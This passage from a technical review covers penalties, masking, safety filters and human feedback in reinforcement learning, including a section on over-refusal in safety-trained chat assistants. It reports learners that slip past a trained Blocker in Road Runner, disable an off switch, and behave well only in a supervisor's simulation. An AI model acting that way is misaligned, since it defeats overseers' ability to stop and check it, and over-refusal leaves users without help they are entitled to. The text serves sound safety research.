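$$\kappa_\tau = \eta\,\phi(s^*)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,\pi_\tau(a\mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,\phi(s)\,\big]$$

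where $\eta$ is the step size, the average covers the situations visited so far, and $A_\tau(s,a)$ is the action's advantage, its expected return minus the policy's average return in that situation. If $K$ is the sum of these falls up to the first visit to $s^*$, then

$$\pi(a\mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

The result holds if two conditions are met. The invalid action must be worse than the best valid one in every situation visited, so its advantage is negative. The features of $s^*$ must also overlap with the weighted average of the features visited, so $\kappa_\tau$ is positive. The $n$ in the bound comes from the softmax formula. Each update's changes to the $n$ logits add up to zero, so the average of *e* raised to the accumulated changes is at least 1. The sum in the denominator is therefore at least $n$, while the numerator for the suppressed action is $e^{-K}$.

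With ten actions and $K = 5$, the probability is at most $e^{-5}/10$, or about 0.0007. A system that originally tried "descend" on one visit in ten now tries it on fewer than one in 1,400.

The decay is exponential in $K$, but not necessarily in the number of training steps, because $\kappa_\tau$ includes the action's own probability in the situations visited. As the action becomes rare, each further step adds less to $K$. An entropy bonus stops the probability from falling to zero, but the guaranteed minimum can be extremely small. With the discount factor of 0.99 and entropy weight of 0.01 that Huang and Ontañón used, and a largest reward of 1, the minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

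Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions and nine floors. A player can descend only from a ladder, after killing eight monsters on the floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when descending was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million of the billion training steps. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a simpler game of rooms and corridors with 11 actions, the probability of opening a door when standing next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

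An invalid action in Craftax earns 0 points, so the experiment isolates the effect of having no mask, not the effect of a penalty. The updates were negative because 0 was below the policy's average return, just as a score of 0 becomes a penalty when an algorithm subtracts a group average. According to the formula, an explicit penalty would make the advantage more negative and speed up the suppression. The game with doors deducted 0.01 points by default for invalid commands that used no turn, but the researchers did not compare this with a version that deducted nothing.

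The suppression was also temporary. Once the player reached ladders often enough, the policy relearned when to descend, and the largest network finished with an average score of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The main harm was slower training. In the game with doors, the same type of network needed 84% of its training to reach a return of 1.0 without a mask and 63% with one, although both figures varied considerably between runs.

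### Running without the mask

Masking avoids suppression, but it leaves the policy dependent on the mask. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the 24×24 map, the policies selected an invalid unit about 151 times per game, because training with the mask had not taught them to avoid it. Even without the mask, they harvested far more on the three larger maps than any policy trained with penalties.

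The drop was much larger in Craftax, where policies that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with a mask scored −0.9 without it, meaning the player lost health and achieved almost nothing. The researchers found that the network's features were similar whether an action was valid or invalid, with correlations of about 0.8 or higher. The network had not learned to tell these situations apart because the mask had done so during training.

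One remedy is to keep the mask during training and also teach the network to predict which actions are valid. The network gets an extra output for each action, trained on the game's own rules, that estimates whether the action is currently valid. These outputs share features with the policy, so the policy also gains features that distinguish a ladder from bare floor. With this change, the correlation fell to about 0.4. After training, the predictions can replace the mask.

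With predicted masks, the largest network scored 43.2, about 2% below the 43.9 of the one trained without any mask. It was further below the 48.8 that the same network scored with the true mask. The result also depended on how training weighted different mistakes. The successful version gave most weight to mistakes that would change the policy's behaviour. A version without this weighting scored only 21.2 with predicted masks, because an error about a rare but necessary action matters much more than one about an action the policy would never choose.

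The method requires a reliable way to tell during training whether an output is valid. Games and simulated factories can provide this, but no set of rules determines in advance which replies from a chat assistant would be harmful.

### Evasive replies and refusals of harmless requests

Developers therefore train chat assistants on judgements of their replies, made by people or by other models. Assistants trained to avoid harmful replies often refuse harmless requests too, which is called over-refusal. This resembles the suppression of "descend", because helping is wrong for most requests in safety training but right for others that look similar.

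Anthropic described the problem early on in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid people to converse with language models and choose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then trained a preference model to predict which reply people would judge better, and used its score as the reward for the assistant. Preference models trained mainly on one kind of judgement did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained mainly to recognise harmless replies tended to score unhelpful replies higher. Bai and colleagues warned that too much emphasis on avoiding harm can produce "safe" replies that do not address what the person needs.

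A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), reports that these assistants were often evasive on sensitive subjects, giving stock replies such as "I can't answer that". Raters had been told to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies, and the assistants' harmlessness ratings fell late in training, possibly because their replies were becoming more evasive.

Bai and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to how they collected the data. Whenever someone chose the more harmful reply, the conversation continued from it. This method explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

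This evidence does not separate the effect of penalising harmful replies from the effect of rewarding evasive ones. When a judge compares two replies, the preferred one gains whatever the other loses, so an evasive reply that beat a harmful one earned a reward. Evasion may even have been the best policy under that reward, in which case it was not a failure of learning like the one in the harvesting game. Training against harmful replies also does not always produce evasiveness. *Constitutional AI* reports that the next assistant, which learned from an AI model's judgements of harmlessness, was "virtually never evasive".

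Mistaken judgements about harmless requests do not fully explain over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained on correct safety labels may still refuse harmless requests, and that existing remedies do little to explain why.

One likely reason penalties suppress outputs that were never rejected is that training on one request also changes how the model responds to similar requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on harmful prompts paired with refusals. It then tracked the probability of refusal during training for a harmful prompt, one that only appeared harmful and an ordinary one. The probability of refusing the ordinary prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training. The paper attributes this to repeated training on refusals, which carries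 over to any prompt the model represents similarly to the harmful ones. Three prompts are too few to estimate how often the model refuses harmless requests.

This training gave the model refusals to imitate. Making refusals more likely makes helpful replies less likely, so over-refusal can arise without an explicit penalty. To measure what a penalty adds, researchers would need to train the same model on the same accepted replies, with and without penalties for harmful replies, and compare how often each version refuses harmless requests. None of the results above comes from such a comparison.

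A harmless request can resemble a harmful one in wording that has nothing to do with harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the explicitly harmful words from harmful training prompts. For example, "write a step-by-step guide to building a bomb" would become "write a step-by-step guide to building". The paper calls the remaining text a refusal trigger. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to these triggers than the ones they answered were. This supports the explanation that the triggers caused the refusals, although closeness alone does not prove it.

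Researchers measure over-refusal with collections such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which include harmless prompts that contain alarming words. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits a range of models for both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests. Such an audit can compare finished models, but it cannot show which part of their training caused the refusals.

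*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* describes a remedy called DCR, which adds a stage before safety training to help the model distinguish more clearly between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer. This resembles the prediction of validity in Craftax. Another method, SCANS, instead adjusts the model's internal activations in the layers most important for safety.

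### Rewarding the safe part of an answer

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply. When the researchers gave the model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it answered one fully and refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. This training had made the decision depend on the wording of the request, even though the danger lay in the content of the answer. OpenAI then changed the reward so that the choice was no longer simply between answering and refusing.

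In the new method, one model scores each reply for safety, $s$, and another scores it for helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Suppose a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses. A complete answer with dangerous detail might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous detail might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The unsafe answer still loses reward, but the bare refusal now earns the least of the three.

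Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with the older refusal training and one with the new method. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new version was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for harmless and mixed ones. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the older one 30%, and the two had similar safety ratings (0.90 and 0.87).

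On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of which only looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. OpenAI's GPT-5, which also used the new method, did better than o3 on both measures, but the two models differ in many other ways.

The controlled comparison keeps the architecture and the rest of the training the same, so it is good evidence that the new safety training as a whole works better. It does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the new method still penalised unsafe replies but also added a reward for helpfulness and changed the examples the model imitated before reinforcement learning. It is also limited as evidence about over-refusal, because the gain was small on harmless prompts, where over-refusal would occur. The largest gain came on malicious prompts, where refusing is often right and the model improved by refusing more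 usefully.

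## What happens when rejected actions are also blocked

A penalty on its own teaches a robot to avoid an accident only after it has had one. Designers therefore often add blocking, in which a filter replaces each unsafe action the policy proposes with a safe one. They can also penalise the policy for proposing the unsafe action, or leave the reward unchanged. This choice often matters little while the filter is running, but it can determine whether the policy is useful once the filter is removed.

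### Which action gets the credit

When a filter replaces an action, there are two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one that took effect, but only one outcome. Suppose a robot at a ledge proposes "forward", the filter sends "stop" instead, and stopping earns 1 point. If the update credits "stop" with the point, the record is accurate, but the robot learns nothing about "forward". If the update credits "forward", the robot learns to value walking off the ledge as much as stopping. If the update penalises "forward", the robot becomes less likely to propose it, without having to fall first.

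*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to treat a proposed action that has been blocked and replaced. In both, the learner updates the executed action with the reward it earned. The learner then either penalises the proposed action or gives it the same reward as its replacement.

The learning algorithm limits which action can be stored for training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from actions its current policy proposes, has to store the proposed action. If the policy proposes "forward" nine times in ten and "stop" once, but the filter always executes "stop", storing the executed action would make "stop" appear ten times as often as the policy proposed it. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from actions its policy did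 not propose, so it can store "stop" as though an expert had demonstrated it.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of blocking with a penalty. In its example, a learner moves around a grid with lava pits that carry a 200-point penalty. When the learner tries to step into one, the overseer keeps it on its current square and reports a reward of −200 or lower. The learner gets no signal that someone intervened, so the move appears to bring a large penalty.

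They tested the idea on a simplified version of Pong in which exceeding a speed limit counted as a catastrophe, with a program in place of the human overseer. After 400,000 actions, learners without the block performed almost as well as those with it, on average over 16 runs. But their total return over the whole period was about five times worse, because they had to break the limit to learn about it. In this game, the penalty alone eventually produced nearly the same behaviour, and blocking mainly prevented violations during learning.

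### Human blocking in three Atari games

In harder games, penalties alone did not prevent every catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues chose one kind of catastrophe for each of three Atari games. Each kind could be avoided at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | "Up" | None |
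| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Another choice by the policy, after a penalty | 0.0001 per frame |

A person blocked actions for 4.5 hours while the games ran at reduced speed. The Blocker, a classifier that imitated the person's decisions, then took over for the next 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame, 50 times the rate with blocking.

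For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained other learners that had the same human protection at the start but afterwards received only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return possible in a game, so that no catastrophe could lead to a net gain. The Space Invaders algorithm limited every reward to +1 or −1, so such a large penalty wasn't possible in that game. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than those with no oversight, but the rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. The blocked learners also improved faster and reached higher scores.

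### Why the penalty wore off

The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while training on something else. Once a policy avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving the penalty but continues to learn from the rest of the game. Those updates change parameters that the policy also uses to avoid the zone, so they can gradually make the catastrophic action more likely again. Eventually the policy tries the action, receives another penalty and learns to avoid it again.

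Saunders and colleagues checked this in Pong by counting how often a blocked learner *attempted* a catastrophe. They compared normal training with a policy frozen by setting its learning rate to zero. They also compared ordinary sampling with always taking the most likely action.

| Learning | Choice of action | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Sampled | 0.012 | 0.004 |
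| On | Most likely | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Off | Sampled | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Off | Most likely | 0 | 0 |

Removing random sampling while learning continued raised the rate of attempts. It would have lowered the rate if the attempts had mainly been unlucky samples. The rate fell only when learning stopped, dropping to a quarter of its former level with sampling and to zero without sampling. Even after the policy had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

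This is good evidence of forgetting, but it comes from one game. Freezing the policy is not a dependable remedy either, since a policy frozen during a lapse would keep making the same mistake. With the Blocker in place, a lapse in Pong did no damage, because it stopped the action and the agent relearned from the penalty to avoid it.

### A death that the Blocker missed

In Road Runner, the learner found a weakness in the Blocker. The player scores points by eating birdseed while running from a coyote. Dying at exactly the right moment on Level 1 makes the player repeat part of it, and a learner can score more by doing this than by playing Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Learning systems were already known to exploit this, and blocking deaths on Level 1 should have prevented it.

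An early version of the Blocker kept the death rate low for 16 million frames, but the rate then climbed almost to that of learners with no oversight. Videos showed the player running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker misclassified this position as safe because it looked so different from the training examples. The learner was penalised only for actions the Blocker rejected, so any dangerous action it missed was neither blocked nor penalised.

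This is a case of gaming the rejection signal, since the deaths continued and only the rejections stopped. Random exploration produced many ways of dying, and the learning algorithm reinforced one that got past the Blocker and scored well. (Language models exploit trained checkers in a similar way.)

To repair the Blocker, the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and then retrained it. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

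Penalties also make it harder to collect examples for the Blocker, because they make catastrophes rare. In Pong, the person needed about 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting 120 catastrophes took about four hours. After penalties had trained the learner to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 would have taken about 110 days.

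Space Invaders had a related problem. After the person blocked the learner from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the person had no chance to label shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the player in the centre or on the right.

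### Drones that depend on the filter

A trained policy may have to work without its filter, for example if the filter is too slow for the final machine. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested how the size of the penalty affects how well a policy works without the filter. They trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure-eight path. At each step, their filter predicted the next 0.4 seconds of flight. If a command could lead outside the limits on position, speed or tilt, the filter made the smallest change that kept the drone safe.

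The reward for a step was at most 1, for being exactly on the path, and a flight had 250 steps. The penalty was a weight $\alpha$ times the squared size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

The researchers made the permitted area 5% smaller than the path, so a policy could not follow the path exactly without breaking the limits. They also trained policies without the filter, some with a fixed penalty for each step outside the limits. The returns below exclude all penalties.

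| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, a thousandfold difference in the penalty changed the return by less than 12 points. Without it, policies trained with the two smaller penalties were almost useless.

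For example, suppose a simplified filter reduces any command above 1 to exactly 1. Commands of 1.2, 3 and 10 then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so only the penalty can train the policy to favour one over another. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty for a command of 1.2 is 0.004 points, which is tiny compared with a step's reward of up to 1. With $\alpha = 10$, it is 0.4 points. A policy trained with the small penalty can keep sending excessive commands while the filter corrects them, but once the filter is removed, the drone executes those commands unchanged.

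The filter was still needed even when the penalty was large. When the researchers removed it, every policy broke the limits, although policies with larger penalties did so less often. At $\alpha = 10$, returns were equal with and without the filter, but they were less reliable without it, with a standard deviation of 50 points rather than 14.

In principle, a penalty for corrections should not change the best behaviour while the filter is on, because a policy that can propose the safe replacement itself gets the same result without the penalty. A penalty without blocking, by contrast, can make quitting or abstaining the best choice. Yet the return still fell with the filter on, from 214.1 to 202.4, as the penalty grew from 1 to 100. One likely reason is that a learning policy varies its commands at random. Close to a limit, some of these variations cross it, so a large penalty teaches the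 policy to keep further away than necessary.

The penalty also made the commands smoother when the filter was on. A policy that doesn't account for its filter may repeatedly try to exceed a limit and be corrected, which makes the flight jerky. The researchers' measure of how sharply the commands changed fell from 9.4 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 3.0 at $\alpha = 100$.

They then flew a real Crazyflie with the filter on. Policies trained with the filter and penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 scored 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5 out of a possible 375. A policy trained with neither scored 263.5, but one trained with only a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7. Training with the filter therefore added little to the final return compared with using that violation penalty alone. The filter's advantage was clearer during training, when the simulated drone was outside its limits on 2.7% to 11.9% of steps with the filter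 and 14.3% with only the violation penalty.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also reports that learners did better when they received −100 for each blocked action than when they received no feedback about it. Policies trained with the filter but without this feedback did not learn the safety constraints. When the researchers removed the filter, these policies performed worse and caused more violations than policies that had never had one. The penalty helped little when the filter blocked only very risky actions. It reduced violations significantly when the filter also blocked slightly risky ones, presumably because the learner was then penalised for many more of the actions it needed to avoid.

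### If the filter always stays on

A learner's dependence on a filter is a fault only if someone might remove the filter. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the learner never has to avoid unsafe proposals if the filter replaces each one with a safe action. The learner can assign the safe action's reward to the unsafe proposal, even though the best policy may then include unsafe proposals. They also point out that a penalty cannot guarantee that the final policy contains no unsafe proposals, so the filter would have to stay on either way.

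Their filter, which they call a shield, comes from a formal statement of the safety rules and a rough model of the environment. A program works out in advance which actions could lead to a state where a violation is no longer avoidable. In one example, a learner controls the inflow to a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, and after each change the valve must keep its position for three seconds. If nothing flows out, opening it adds up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. A filter that waited until the tank was nearly full would act too late. (A shield can also work by masking, as in the software that *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.)

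Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that such a filter need not reduce performance, even without any penalty for corrections. Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions in state $s$ after which the system can still stay safe forever. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s), \qquad \phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

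According to the theorem, if a policy's return with this filter is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the return of the best policy that never fails. This is because the system executes only safe actions, whatever a policy proposes, so no filtered policy can beat the best safe one. The filter also leaves any policy that proposes only safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available.

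The theorem has demanding assumptions. The filter must stop every action that would make failure unavoidable and no others, training must start from states where safety is still possible, and the environment and the filter must not change over time. The same filter must also stay in place after training, so the theorem is consistent with the drone results, in which policies trained with small penalties flew well until the researchers removed the filter.

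*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) notes that an inaccurate filter, or shield, may discard the best safe action, and training cannot then recover the lost return. Abel and colleagues give a rule that avoids this when the overseer's estimate of each action's value is known to be within $\beta$ points of the truth. The estimated difference between two actions can then be wrong by up to $2\beta$, so the overseer should block only actions whose estimates are more than $2\beta$ below the highest estimate. This never blocks the best action, and every remaining action is truly at most $4\beta$ worse. However, the rule lets some bad actions through, which may be unacceptable if they are dangerous.

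Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal between obstacles and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and it allowed some violations. The other simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed a backup policy. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, because it could check that the car would come to a safe stop. Not every machine has such a simple safe state. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of ordinary training, in which a violation ended the episode.

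Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) also trained without a penalty for the size of corrections. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, they trained a planner for a simulated car that drifts around bends. A filter corrects the planner's choice of curve during both training and use, and the reward depends mainly on how closely the car follows the path. They did not compare this with a version that penalises corrections.

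### How interruptions bias a learner without a penalty

Leaving out the penalty does not always make blocking neutral. If an intervention lowers the return, a learner may start to avoid situations where interventions happen. In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) restates their definition and extends it to drones whose operators take control for a while and then hand it back. In simplified notation, the probability of executing action $a$ is

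$$\theta I\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a) + (1-\theta I)\,\pi(a)$$

Here $I$ indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, $\theta$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect, $\pi_{\text{int}}$ is the policy that then takes over, and $\pi$ is the learner's own policy.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a long route worth 7 points or a short one worth 10. The short route has a crossing where the robot can "go", which earns the 10 points, or "stop", which ends the trip with nothing. A person makes it stop there half the time. Nobody penalises the robot, but the short route now earns only 5 points on average, so a robot that learns from its actual returns will learn to avoid the person by taking the long route.

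Whether this happens depends on a detail of the update. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that learn a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After a step that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, both move $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}})$$

At the crossing, both Q-learning and Sarsa learn that "go" is worth 10 and "stop" is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher number, 10, to value the short route however often the person intervenes, so it still chooses that route. Sarsa uses the value of the action that followed, which is "go" half the time and "stop" half the time. With a discount factor of 1, its value for the short route averages 5, so it chooses the long route.

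Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended Orseau and Armstrong's result on Q-learning, which covered interruptions, to any rule for replacing actions. They also showed that Sarsa ignores interventions too after a small change, which is to use a fresh sample from the learner's own policy in the target instead of the executed action. Both guarantees require the system to keep executing every action in every state. If the person stopped the robot at every crossing, it would never learn the value of "go".

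The protection also depends on crediting the action that was executed. If the person makes the robot stop after it proposes "go", but the update records that "go" earned nothing, the value of "go" falls to 5. Q-learning then avoids the crossing too. Penalising the proposal has a similar effect. The Space Invaders learner that stayed away from the other barriers used a form of Q-learning, but its updates penalised the actions the person blocked.

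Ignoring interventions has disadvantages too. Langlois and Everitt tested four learning methods in a grid where a supervisor could stop the learner unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which tries variations of a whole policy and favours those with higher total returns. In another grid, the learner could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank the whisky because they also ignored this interference with their actions. The other two methods avoided it.

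In a third test, a supervisor checked the policy in simulation. A learner could do a task properly for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the reward for 3. If the policy exploited the same flaw in the simulation, the supervisor stopped the real task and the learner lost 3 points. In all 100 runs, Q-learning and the modified Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw in both places, so the supervisor stopped them. Ordinary Sarsa stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervened and exploiting the flaw earned 1 point. The evolution strategy behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the highest return of the four. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and the modified Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low returns, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

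## When people supply the rejection

In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, the person who blocked catastrophes followed one rule, and the agent's penalty for breaking it stayed the same. People who train a system by their own judgement are less consistent. They praise more than they criticise, comment on actions the system hasn't taken yet, and raise their standards as it improves.

Training from human verdicts can go wrong because people approved of the wrong outputs, or because the learning algorithm treated sensible verdicts as if they meant something else. One way to tell which happened is to give the same verdicts to a different learning algorithm and see whether the problem remains.

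### Teaching a robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, and could pick up, put down and use objects. Participants sent rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse up or down. They could click on an object first to mark a reward as being about that object, but the learning algorithm, a form of Q-learning, treated these rewards like any others. All but one participant taught Sophie the task.

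On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so her progress does not explain the imbalance. Some participants said they believed she would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that scolding seemed useless to participants, because a Q-learner may not visibly react to a negative reward until it returns to the same situation.

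Participants also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it stood on the shelf. Leaving it there was not part of the recipe, so the reward made sense only as advice to pick it up. The algorithm could not interpret it that way and instead raised the value of what Sophie had just done. The advice was good, so the fault lay with the learner, or at least with the interface.

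The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because participants had noticed that their feedback was working. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as the novelty wore off. Many participants also stopped clicking on particular objects once they saw that it made no difference. The feedback therefore changed with the person's idea of how the learner worked, whereas a standard reward function stays fixed.

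Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the learner: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that shows the teacher what the learner is doing, and a direct response to errors, such as Sophie putting an object back down when someone scolds her for picking it up. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) added the guidance channel and found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

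### What TAMER assumes

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is a method designed for human feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes it in three parts.

The first part works out which action a verdict refers to, because people take time to react. In one experiment, each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, and the program matched each key press to the period 0.15 to 0.4 seconds earlier. If someone presses the key 0.2 seconds into a new step, 80% of that period falls in the previous step, so the previous action gets 80% of the credit and the new one gets 20%.

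The second part trains a model to predict the feedback each action would receive in each situation. The third chooses the action with the highest prediction and ignores what might follow, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. TAMER therefore assumes that the trainer has already considered an action's later consequences. If so, the learner doesn't need to plan. But it learns only what to do at each step, not the task's goal, so the trainer has to teach it every step.

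Knox and Stone note that earlier methods for learning from human reward also used unusually low discount factors, though nobody had explained why this worked. They argue that looking far ahead is dangerous for a learner because people prefer giving praise.

### How a learner can farm praise

Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk up a path and enter the house. The owner gives 1 point of praise for each step towards the door, a mild scolding of 0.5 points for each step back, and 5 points for going in, which ends the lesson. A dog on the doorstep can go in. It can also step back and forward again, for a net gain of half a point, and repeat this for as long as it likes. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, doing this forever is worth

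$$\frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

| Discount factor | Going in | Stepping back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 24.6 |

The far-sighted learner never enters the house. This is the same problem as the bicycle that rode in circles, except that the rewards come from a person who is trying to help. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit, and other researchers call it a positive reward cycle. A scolding of 0.9 points would make entering the house the better choice even at a discount factor of 0.99. Potential-based shaping would remove the loop, but a trainer giving spontaneous feedback is unlikely to balance that feedback so exactly.

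People seem to give too little negative feedback. Knox and Stone examined 46 people who had trained TAMER learners to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a steep hill. Forty-five gave more praise than blame in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose learners could not clear ten lines per game gave more praise than blame.

To test what a far-sighted learner would do with this feedback, they kept the 19 models of human reward from the car task fixed and trained new learners on them with different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 learners ended with the worst possible performance. The researchers watched five of them, and all five were driving in circles. Under all 19 models, learners received more reward per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, so those that failed the task received more reward than those that did it.

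The feedback was identical, so the difference came from the learner. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the trainers had been teaching a short-sighted learner and might have treated a far-sighted one differently.

In a second experiment that allowed for this, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, using one key for reward and another for punishment. Each person taught a learner with one of five discount factors, and 42 people remained after the researchers removed incomplete or unsuitable data. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Trainers did adapt. Everyone who taught the most short-sighted learner gave more reward than punishment, while most of those who taught the two most far-sighted learners gave more punishment. But this was often not enough to prevent positive circuits, and at least one appeared in 35 of the 42 reward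 models, including half of those from people who had mostly punished.

Knox and Stone reject making all feedback negative so that finishing quickly is always best, because the learner would then treat every ending as a success, including failures. Instead, they send the robot back to the start when it reaches the water and let it count the praise it will earn on the next attempt, so reaching the goal no longer cuts off praise. In an experiment with this change, the learners with a discount factor of 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success.

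Once it was safe, looking ahead also helped learners adapt to change. When Knox and Stone blocked the best route after training, nine of the 19 successful learners with a discount factor of 0.99 still found the water, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. The learners at 0.99 had apparently learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned a route.

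The remedy requires a learner that can update its estimates for the whole maze many times per step. When Knox and Stone used a method that mostly updated nearby squares, as learners in larger tasks usually must, the robot took an average of 272 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93. They suspect the robot stayed near familiar squares because the praise made those squares look better than unexplored ones.

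### Praise as information

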